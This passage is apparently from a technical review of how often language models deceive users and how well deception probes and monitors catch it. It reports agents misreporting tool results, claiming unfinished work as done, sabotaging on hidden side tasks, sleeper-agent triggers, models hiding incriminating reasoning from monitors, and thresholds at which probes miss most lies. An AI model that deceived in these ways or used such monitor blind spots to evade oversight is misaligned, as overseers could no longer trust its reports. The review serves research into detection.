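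Training can also change the rate. OpenAI taught two models to read and reason about rules against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of their own aims. Covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. Either way, a rate measured on one version of a model may be very inaccurate for the next.

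### Deception that nobody asked for

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) argues that spontaneous deception matters most in practice because a deployed model usually has no instruction to deceive. An ordinary failure can trigger it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that gave confident answers after their tools or files failed. One agent reported a specific dose for a drug after its log recorded "Dose found: None". Others took numbers from a different file and presented them as coming from the document the user had named. These cases are illustrative and don't show how often such deception occurs.

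A conflict of interest can also be enough to make a model lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) covers 112 customer-service cases in eight domains. The test first confirms with a neutral question that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to, then gives the agent an incentive to deny it. Across 18 models, the rate of lying from incentive alone varied substantially by model family and domain.

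Deception is hard to tell from error when a model has no incentive to deceive. Wu and colleagues gave models puzzles about whether one person could contact another through a chain of links. They took errors skewed in one direction as evidence of a hidden intention, and compared each answer with the model's later answer to an easier question to infer what it had believed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the later answer shows only what the model favours after an easier question, not what it believed when it gave the first answer. A model can make systematic mistakes and contradict itself without trying to mislead anyone. Counts of spontaneous deception may therefore include honest errors, which would make the base rate look too high.

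### Developers' figures from ordinary traffic

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described monitoring the model's hidden reasoning in real use for signs of deception. According to AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), it was the first leading developer to say this explicitly. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the deception rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6 percent of production traffic. The figure came from monitoring the model's reasoning in large samples from a trial on live traffic before release. The monitors looked for replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, including lies about tools, made-up citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and false claims to be working in the background.

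Williams and colleagues at OpenAI broke deception down by type, using about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. A GPT-5 grader read the last reply in each conversation together with the model's reasoning. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 replies.

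| Type of deception | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 322 |
| Claims to have done a task it has not done | 256 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 247 |
| Misreports or invents tool results | 65 | 207 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49 | 35 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 35 |

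One reply can belong to several rows, so the overall rate lies between the largest row and the sum of all rows. That gives 0.27 to 0.91 percent for GPT-5.2 and 0.32 to 1.11 percent for GPT-5.4. The upper figure for GPT-5.2 is below the 1.6 percent in its system card. Somewhat different categories, graders and traffic together changed the measured rate for the same model by a factor of at least 1.8. These rates are per reply, so the share of conversations with at least one deceptive reply would be higher.

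The published figures for coding agents are vaguer. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs by agents used inside the company. Deception appeared in less than 1 percent of traffic, and the monitor detected no scheming or sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of real internal coding sessions with simulated tools. Researchers graded any misaligned behaviour, deceptive or not, from 0 to 4, and found severity 3 in 0.01 percent of cases and severity 4 in none.

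Those low numbers depend on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Its recall was 97.6 percent on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI's researchers had labelled severity 3, but 69 percent on 63 borderline ones. The researchers also removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a type nobody had anticipated. The monitor then gave fewer than half of the severity 3 cases a score of 3. The true number of cases of a rare and unfamiliar form of deception could therefore be at least twice the monitor's count.

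All of these measurements also depend on the model's reasoning to reveal deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Some of the drop in flags may therefore have occurred because the monitors caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra also did better in tests of what the models told users, giving a quarter as many misleading reports on coding tasks as Sol. OpenAI had selected those tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match real use.

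### What zero observed cases show

Claude Opus 5 deceived in none of 472 runs, but its true rate on such tasks may not be zero. If a model deceives in a share p of runs, the chance of no deception in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n runs with no deception, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 472 runs, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

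If 0.6 percent of transcripts were deceptive, a company with a million transcripts a day would have 6,000 deceptive ones. The test found no deception, which is consistent with any rate from zero to 0.6 percent, so a probe with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate could have a precision anywhere from zero to 36 percent. Researchers would need 30,000 runs without a case of deception to show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, and 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001 percent.

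Even the 0.6 percent limit may be too low. The variants come from only 257 tasks, and if variants of the same task tend to have the same outcome, the effective sample is smaller. With 257 independent runs, the limit would be 1.2 percent. If the auditor missed half of the deception, the limit would double. The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, and Xu and colleagues found deception rates of at least 9 percent for the same model on other tasks.

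Larger samples can reveal rarer failures, but not the rarest. Williams and colleagues calculated that with 700,000 conversations they could expect to notice a new type of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least one reply in 35,000, assuming their audit finds any type that appears ten times. They point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of a million. A company with a million conversations a day would encounter it about every ten days.

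### Estimating the base rate from a probe's alerts

An operator who already runs a probe could try to work backwards from how often it raises an alert. Since the alert rate, A, equals F + π(R − F), the base rate is

π = (A − F) / (R − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a probe flags 1.2 percent of traffic, with a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The estimated base rate is (1.2 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 0.21 percent. If the false-positive rate is really 1.2 percent, the estimate is zero. If the rate is 1.3 percent, the estimate is negative, which is impossible, so at least one input is wrong.

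The method therefore needs a very precise value for F. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, deception raises the alert rate from 1 percent to 1.0094 percent. To measure F with a standard error of half that difference, the operator would need about 4.5 million transcripts known to be benign. Ordinary traffic cannot replace these transcripts. If the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of traffic that contains some deception, the probe will flag about 1 percent of similar traffic however much deception there is, so the formula will always give an estimate near zero.

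The same correction applies to the 1.6 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, since that is also an alert rate. OpenAI gave no error rates with the figure. If its monitors caught 80 percent of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones, the true rate of deception would be about 0.8 percent. If they flagged only 0.1 percent of honest replies, it would be about 1.9 percent. When GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than its predecessor, OpenAI suspected false positives caused by the process it uses to remove personal details from conversations.

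Uncertainty about recall can matter just as much. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a lie detector on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The detector separated lies the models were told to tell from truthful replies almost perfectly. At its working threshold, however, it flagged only 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's. If these values replace the 95 percent recall in the example, with F still at 1 percent, the estimated base rate rises from 0.21 percent to 2.5 percent using the smaller model's recall and 20 percent using the larger model's.

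Reviewers can estimate the base rate without knowing the false positive rate, F, by reading a sample of the alerts. If a probe flags 1.2 percent of traffic and reviewers find that 84 of 500 sampled alerts are real, then real alerts make up 16.8 percent of that 1.2 percent, or about 0.2 percent of traffic. Dividing by the recall gives the base rate. If the reviewers judge correctly, sampling error is only about 20 percent of the estimate in either direction. Without a trustworthy figure for recall, the 0.2 percent is still useful as a minimum for the base rate.

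To find out how much deception there is beyond that minimum, reviewers have to read transcripts the probe did not flag. If they read 3,000 at random and find no deception, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent of unflagged traffic, at 95 percent confidence. For the company with a million transcripts a day, that limit still allows almost 1,000 missed cases a day. Reading the 3,000 transcripts takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

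### When one average hides several rates

Together, the nine models in *AgentDecept* deceived in 424 of 4,080 runs, or 10.4 percent, but individual rates varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was more than twice the average, while three models were at about 2 percent or below. Rates also varied by situation. Authority notices accounted for the largest number of deceptive runs for most models, although they made up 40 percent of the variants. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Qwen3.7-Max's rate of active deception was 13 percentage points higher with English prompts than with Chinese ones.

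According to a post by OpenAI, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, the browser-as-calculator behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception at deployment and came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

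Differences in how often models deceive affect the choice of threshold. Suppose a company runs ten models with 100,000 transcripts each per day. One model deceives in 1 percent of its transcripts and the other nine in 0.001 percent, so the average is about 0.1 percent. If the probe has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent on every model, the deceptive model produces 1,940 alerts a day, of which 49 percent are real. The other nine together produce about 9,000 alerts a day, of which eight or nine are real.

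If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, applying the cost rule to the average base rate means flagging any score that is at least 10 times as common among deceptive transcripts as among honest ones. The right ratio is about 1 for the deceptive model and about 1,000 for the others, so the shared threshold is much too strict for the deceptive model and much too lenient for the rest. The company could fix this with separate thresholds, but it would first have to identify the deceptive model, which it could do by comparing the share of each model's alerts that are real.

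Measuring recall across mixed types of deception can also hide a probe's failure to catch the most serious type. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 deceptive transcripts contain everyday false reports, of which the probe catches 95 percent, and 10 contain strategic deception, of which it catches 20 percent. Overall recall is 94 percent, yet the probe misses eight of the ten cases that matter most. Those ten cases are too few to have much effect on a threshold chosen for good average recall. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that the counts of flags on mundane tasks in OpenAI's simulation cannot support general claims about a model's alignment.

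Deception that depends on a rare trigger is even harder to account for, because the operator cannot separate the affected traffic in advance. Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. If such a trigger appeared in one transcript in 10,000 and the model always deceived when it did, a random test of 472 transcripts would have a 95 percent chance of finding nothing. An operator who set the threshold for the average rate of 0.01 percent would treat a transcript with the trigger like any other, even though the model would always deceive in it.

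## Benchmark experiments: recall at a one percent false-positive rate

Recall is easier to measure than precision, which depends on a base rate that is hard to measure. Researchers can measure recall by running a probe on items they already know to be deceptive. Most published tests measure recall at a one percent false-positive rate, with results from about 5 percent to 92 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in the kind of deception and the model tested.

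### Where the one percent convention comes from

The convention of reporting recall at a one percent false-positive rate comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. They set the threshold to flag one percent of ordinary chat replies and reported a recall of at least 96 percent. Later studies adopted the same rate, which makes probes easier to compare.

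When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented this probe, they could reproduce the 96 percent only by copying the discrepancy described earlier, in which the released code took its percentile over single tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, recall on the roleplaying test was 73.2 percent. They do not explain why the token threshold was so much lower, but differences in reply length could be one cause. Suppose 98 of 100 calibration replies have 300 tokens each, and the other two have 3 tokens each and unusually high scores. The two short replies supply 6 of the 29,406 tokens, too few to affect the 99th percentile of tokens. But they make up 2 percent of the replies, so they determine the 99th percentile of replies, which is much higher.

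According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team had itself warned that the choice of threshold was very unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could change recall a lot. This is because a one percent threshold sits in the thin upper tail of the benign scores. If many deceptive replies score close to the threshold, shifting it slightly changes whether many of them are flagged.

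The correction hardly changes the number of alerts, but it raises the estimate of missed deception. Based on the published figure, a company with 100 deceptive transcripts a day would expect to miss 4 of them, but it would actually miss about 27.

The one percent rate is a round number with no special relevance to deception. Researchers can measure it with a modest number of benign items, whereas measuring a rate of 0.01 percent takes about a hundred times as many. The convention therefore suits researchers with small test sets better than operators with heavy traffic, who may need the lower rate.

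### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also ran their own experiment and found that recall depends strongly on where the lies come from. In the first half, they prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions. They used 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty, and kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt.

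In the second half, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, which produced 13 model organisms of seven types. One type assumes the user is a woman. It chooses feminine verb forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when the user asks whether it knows. Another type deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's reasoning showed it held the hidden belief.

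They compared three detectors that read something other than the model's text, each with its threshold set to flag one percent of Alpaca replies. The first was the Goldowsky-Dill probe, retrained for each model. The second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message. To train it, they asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny lying. The third detector, which is not a probe, classifies the model from the probabilities it gives to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the reply.

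The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest items left unflagged. With B for balanced accuracy, this means B = (R + 1 − F) / 2, so

R = 2B − 1 + F

The table gives the medians, with the recall they imply if each detector flagged one percent of the honest answers in the test.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Implied recall | Balanced accuracy, trained | Implied recall |
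|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 71% | 0.52 | 5% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 63% | 0.65 | 31% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 71% | 0.50 | 1% |

The implied recalls are rough, because a threshold set on Alpaca may flag more or less than one percent of the honest answers in a different test. If the false-positive rate on that test was 10 percent, the older probe would have caught 14 percent of the trained lies and the newer one 40 percent. Whatever the rate was, the older probe flagged lies only about 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. The fall may also be larger than the difference between the medians. For the two Qwen models before fine-tuning, Cooney and colleagues list balanced accuracies of 0.95 and 0.84 for the older probe and 0.93 and 0.88 for theirs.

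To test whether fine-tuning hides the lies from the probes, they took an ordinary Qwen model and told it in the prompt to keep the user's gender secret. The older probe again did no better than chance, so it seems unable to detect this style of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model but did much worse on the trained models, so its failure there seems to come from the fine-tuning.

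Some of the trained lies may not have been real lies. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60 percent of cases with one base model and 78 percent with the other when a situation called for it without asking about it. These rates are better than those of earlier organisms, but they leave some doubt about what the models believed. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

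On prompted lies, all the detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The experiment can't show whether the same holds for trained lies, because the organisms come from only two base models of the same size. No one trained the organisms to evade the probes, and doing so could lower recall further.

### Liars' Bench and targeted training data

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, had already found weak detection on a mix of prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that both the probe and the method of unrelated questions had balanced accuracies near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. By the formula above, a balanced accuracy of 0.5 means that recall equals the false-positive rate, so a detector with a one percent false-positive rate would catch one percent of lies.

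Faulty labels may explain part of this, but they are unlikely to be the main problem. In the *Liars' Bench* test mentioned earlier, an automated check flagged the supposedly correct answer as doubtful for 34 percent of the items labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. Both kinds of item come from a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and a separate check found that about 30 percent of those questions had a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. If 34 percent of the labelled lies were really honest mistakes, a perfect detector would still have a measured recall of 66 percent, far above chance. The older probe also did about as badly on Cooney and colleagues' own organisms, whose beliefs they had checked more carefully.

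The older probe's training set may also have been too narrow, since it consisted of simple true and false facts. In 2026, Natarajan and colleagues published more varied pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, each targeting a particular kind of deception. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the probe on these pairs, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but the change was much larger for some models. For Qwen3.6-27B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92, which would mean that recall at a one percent false-positive rate rose from 69 to 85 percent. For the closely related Qwen3.5-27B, balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82, which would mean that recall fell from 91 to 65 percent. An operator could not have known in advance which training set would suit its model, and would need known lies from that model to find out.

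### Agents that misreport their work

All of these tests used models that had been told or trained to lie. Zhang and colleagues instead tested probes on agents that misled users under pressure, without being told to. Their test contained 332 runs by Gemini agents. In 37 of these, the agent made a false claim about the work, and 2 more contained only a concealment or an evasion. The table shows how many deceptive runs the probes caught at three thresholds.

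| False-positive rate per benign turn | Falsification probe | Three probes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and the three together had 0.943. Despite its high AUROC, the falsification probe misses four in five deceptive runs at the usual threshold. Its recall is well below the 73.2 percent for the older probe's roleplaying test, although the two figures use different units.

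With only 37 deceptive runs, these recall estimates are imprecise. Catching 7 runs at the one percent threshold is compatible with a true recall of about 10 to 34 percent, and catching 21 at the two percent threshold is compatible with about 41 to 71 percent. By the rule of three, even catching all 37 at the five percent threshold implies only that recall is above about 92 percent. Still, the rise in recall between the one and two percent thresholds is too large to be chance. Fourteen deceptive runs scored between those thresholds, so a small calibration error would have changed recall greatly.

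The false-positive rate here is a share of turns, while recall is a share of runs. A one percent rate per turn could mean false alarms in up to 16 percent of honest 16-turn runs. The true share must be much lower if the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. An AUROC of 0.979 would then mean that honest runs outscore deceptive ones in 2.1 percent of pairs. Of the 37 deceptive runs, 30 fell below the one percent threshold, and any honest run above it outscores all 30. So at most 2.1 × 37/30, or about 2.6 percent, of the honest runs can have scored above the threshold. On that reading, the false alarms were concentrated in a few honest runs, and the difference in units cannot explain the low recall.

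Two features of the probe mentioned earlier may have lowered its recall. It reads the activations of a different model from the one that deceived, and it scores each run by its highest-scoring token, so one accidental spike can rank an honest run near the top.

The training set also had very few real cases of concealment and equivocation, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write deceptive dialogues and honest counterparts from 12 scenario templates. Most operators would have the same shortage. The test contained only two runs with these kinds of deception and none with falsification, so it cannot show whether generated examples are an adequate substitute for real ones.

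### Agents told to sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to solve the shortage of examples with a much larger training set. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something already established. About three quarters are existing dialogues with an extra question at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the assistant answers truthfully or falsely. Another 18 percent come from models that lied in games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The researchers estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that the dataset is largely artificial and that almost none of it comes from the models they probed.

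They trained four kinds of probe on this data. The simplest averages six linear probes, each reading one layer, and the second replaces the linear probes with small neural networks. The EFC ("early-fusion covariance") probe combines the six layers and measures how the activations vary together over many tokens. The axial probe, the large one mentioned earlier, is a small transformer.

The probes were tested on SHADE-Arena, in which agents carry out long tasks with tools. None of the training transcripts came from it. In half of the 700 runs per model, the system prompt also told the agent to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After every step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and scored the activations as described earlier. The table gives recall for the probe that did best on each model at a one percent false-positive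 rate.

| Model | Best probe | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | EFC | 14.0% | 18.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | EFC | 74.7% | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Axial | 75.2% | 82.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | EFC | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | Neural network | 23.2% | 29.0% | 39.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | Axial | 38.6% | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Linear | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |
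| Kimi K3 | EFC | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |

These figures are shares of steps, counting every step after the agent first worked on the side task. On the three largest agents, the best probe caught more of these steps at the one percent threshold than either the Kimi K3 model reading the agent's actions or the agent reading its own. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe's lead over Kimi K3 was 25 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Recall rose with model size among the smaller models, but in the Qwen family it levelled off at about 75 percent for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

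The table somewhat overstates performance, because it shows the best probe for each model, selected after the results were known. No single design was best on every model. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught 45.6 percent at a one percent false-positive rate and the EFC probe caught 29.1 percent. On Kimi K3, the EFC probe did better, with 64.5 percent to the linear probe's 16.4 percent. An operator who chose the EFC probe for every model because it did best on the largest Qwen model would get about a third less recall on Nemotron-3 Ultra than the best probe there.

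The thresholds are also optimistic because they were set on the benign steps of the test itself. Sampling error is small for Qwen3.5-397B, which has 16,896 such steps. The larger uncertainty is whether new benign traffic would resemble these steps, which the test cannot measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments, and call for research on how to fit probes into a monitoring system.

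Sabotage is also far more common in the test than in real traffic. About 22 percent of the Qwen3.5-397B steps in the test count as sabotage. At the one percent threshold, the EFC probe flagged about 3,500 of those steps and 169 benign ones, so 95 percent of its alerts were correct. If 0.01 percent of steps were sabotage, with the same recall and false-positive rate, 0.7 percent of alerts would be correct.

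The probe may also be detecting the secret instructions in the system prompt rather than the misconduct. The design partly guards against this, because more than a third of the benign steps come from sabotage runs before the agent started on the side task, when the same instructions were already in its context. A probe that detected only the instructions would flag these steps too, and a one percent false-positive rate allows very few such errors. However, the agents were following instructions, and an agent that formed its own plan to deceive might have different activations.

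The second benchmark, BashArena, has 628 system-administration and programming tasks, with side tasks such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. One difficulty is that honest agents often do similar things. In most honest runs the agent edited the firewall's list of permitted addresses, and a few agents turned the firewall off while debugging. On a sample of about a quarter of the steps, at a one percent false-positive rate, the EFC probe still had a recall of 73 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, 66 percent for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 92 percent for Kimi K3.

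For these results, the researchers used the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because less specific questions gave too many false positives in long runs. For most combinations of probe and agent, this question raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.12 compared with the one used on SHADE-Arena. It also describes exactly what the agents had been told to do. To detect other forms of deception, such as an agent overstating how thoroughly it tested its code, an operator would need a different question and could not assume the same recall.

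### What AUROC leaves open

Many papers on probes give only an AUROC. To turn it into a recall, one has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that deceptive and benign scores both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Then

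AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

R = Φ(d − z)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the benign average at which the threshold sits. It is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1 percent and 3.72 for 0.01 percent. An AUROC of 0.979 gives d = 2.88, so recall at one percent should be Φ(0.55), or 71 percent. The next table compares this prediction with the falsification probe of Zhang and colleagues, which has the same AUROC.

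| False-positive rate | Recall predicted from AUROC 0.979 | Recall measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 100% |
| 2% | 79% | 57% |
| 1% | 71% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 42% | not measured |
| 0.01% | 20% | not measured |

The measured recall is higher than predicted at the lenient threshold and far lower at the strict one. This would happen if the benign scores were more spread out than the deceptive ones, so that a few honest runs scored above most deceptive runs. With benign scores about four times as spread out, the normal model gives recalls of 19, 57 and 96 percent and an AUROC of 0.979, close to all four published numbers. It also predicts near-zero recall at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 42 percent when the spreads are equal. The fit uses only 37 runs and treats rates per turn as rates per run, so the exact factor is unreliable. But it shows that two probes with the same AUROC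 can have very different recall at the strict thresholds needed when deception is rare.

Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can have very different recall at a one percent false-positive rate. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on the same BashArena steps from Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the transcript had an AUROC of 0.976 and the EFC probe had 0.980. At the one percent threshold, Haiku caught 35 percent of the sabotage steps and the probe caught 73 percent.

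A higher AUROC can go with lower recall. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the axial probe on eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For the organism that promotes itself over other assistants, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17 percent of the lies at a two percent false-positive rate. For the one that secretly assumes the user is a woman, it had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught 48 percent. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including the many that no operator would use because they would flag a third or half of all honest answers.

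The results on Cooney and colleagues' trained organisms are similar. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, but their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. Either the Did-You-Lie probe caught several times as many lies at a similar false-positive rate, or its threshold became more lenient on the new questions. Either difference would matter to an operator, but neither can be seen from the AUROC.

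### Whether larger probes and more data are closing the gap

The results from 2026 look like progress. On trained organisms, Cooney and colleagues' better probe had a median AUROC of 0.75. A few months later, the axial probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues had a median of 0.91 on a largely overlapping set of organisms. On long agent runs, their best probes outperformed most monitors that read the text while using a small fraction of the compute, despite being trained mainly on short artificial dialogues.

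More data was probably the main reason. When Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts, the AUROC rose for all four probes on all three of the largest models, and 9 of the 12 increases were clearly more than chance. The gain for the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B was only 0.007, but even a gain that small may matter. If the AUROC rises from 0.980 to 0.987 and the shape of the distributions stays the same, recall at a one percent false-positive rate rises by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Variety in the data mattered less than expected. With 39,000 transcripts, drawing them from 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

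The case for richer probes is weaker. On SHADE-Arena, they did far better than the linear probe on Kimi K3 but worse on Nemotron-3 Ultra. On the hidden-goal organisms, the median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.91 for the axial probe, so probe size explains little of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues there. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of test items, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's reasoning and only honest denials that the same monitor accepted.

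A simple baseline did about as well on those organisms. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and measured how much more probability it gave to admitting the lie than to denying it. This score had a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median recall of 39 percent at a two percent false-positive rate, compared with 40 percent recall for the axial probe, which was trained on 163,016 transcripts. The probe had higher recall on four of the eight organisms and slightly or much lower recall on the others.

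Recall also varied widely around the median. At the two percent threshold, the axial probe caught 94 percent of one organism's lies and 5 percent of another's. The first organism's hidden goal is to recommend a fictional seller of computing power, and it has this goal only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged only 2 percent of its denials to free users, for whom it has no such goal. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording of a denial. But someone who questioned the model as a free user before release would not have found the hidden goal.

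The organism with 5 percent recall deliberately fails maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it does not fully believe it has this goal when asked about it. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If they are right, the low recall is due less to the probe missing lies than to the model not knowing that it was lying. An operator would still get almost no warning that the model misleads its users.

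Other tests leave out the difficult cases. For falsehoods about topics politically sensitive in China, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. A language model had rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and the test used only answers below 10 or above 90. Real traffic would also include answers in between, such as half-truths, which are likely to have middling probe scores too.

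At a one percent false-positive rate, the highest recall on long agent runs is about 75 percent on SHADE-Arena and 92 percent on BashArena. Both figures are for agents following instructions to sabotage. An operator would want a much stricter threshold when deception is rare, but SHADE-Arena has too few benign steps to test a false-positive rate as low as 0.01 percent. The EFC probe's recalls on Qwen3.5-397B, 73.0, 83.3 and 93.6 percent, closely fit a normal model in which benign scores are about 1.3 times as spread out as deceptive ones. The model also gives an AUROC of 0.987, which matches the highest that the researchers report for SHADE-Arena. A rough extrapolation from this model gives a recall of about 34 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and 11 percent at 0.01 percent.

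Suppose the company with a million transcripts a day had a probe with these error rates per transcript, and 100 of the transcripts were deceptive. At the one percent threshold, the probe would catch 73 of them among about 10,070 alerts. At 0.1 percent, it would catch 34 among about 1,030, and at 0.01 percent, 11 among about 110. Compared with the one percent threshold, the strictest raises precision from 0.7 to 10 percent and cuts review work by about 99 percent, but it misses 89 of the 100 deceptive transcripts.

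## Tests on real user traffic: whether the false-positive rate holds

Recall measured at a 1 percent false-positive rate is useful to an operator only if the threshold still flags about 1 percent of honest traffic after deployment. The deception-probe studies described so far set their thresholds on public instructions, on neutral agent turns (as Zhang and colleagues did) or on the test data, so their false-positive rates were not measured on real user traffic. The closest test on real users' prompts is of jailbreak detectors, a related tool. In that test, a linear probe with thresholds set to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts flagged 12 to 26 percent.

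### Thresholds from curated prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, and the fifth only measures how unusual the text is. One detector was a linear probe, the same kind of classifier as a simple deception probe, trained by logistic regression on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.

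For each detector, they set a threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted how many harmless prompts the detector flagged in samples of 500 from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. They also set new thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts and measured average recall over twelve families of jailbreak. The table gives the results for the linear probe.

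| Model | False positives on ToxicChat (Dolly 5% threshold) | False positives on WildChat (Dolly 5% threshold) | Recall (Dolly 5% threshold) | Recall (ToxicChat 5% threshold) | Recall (ToxicChat 1% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
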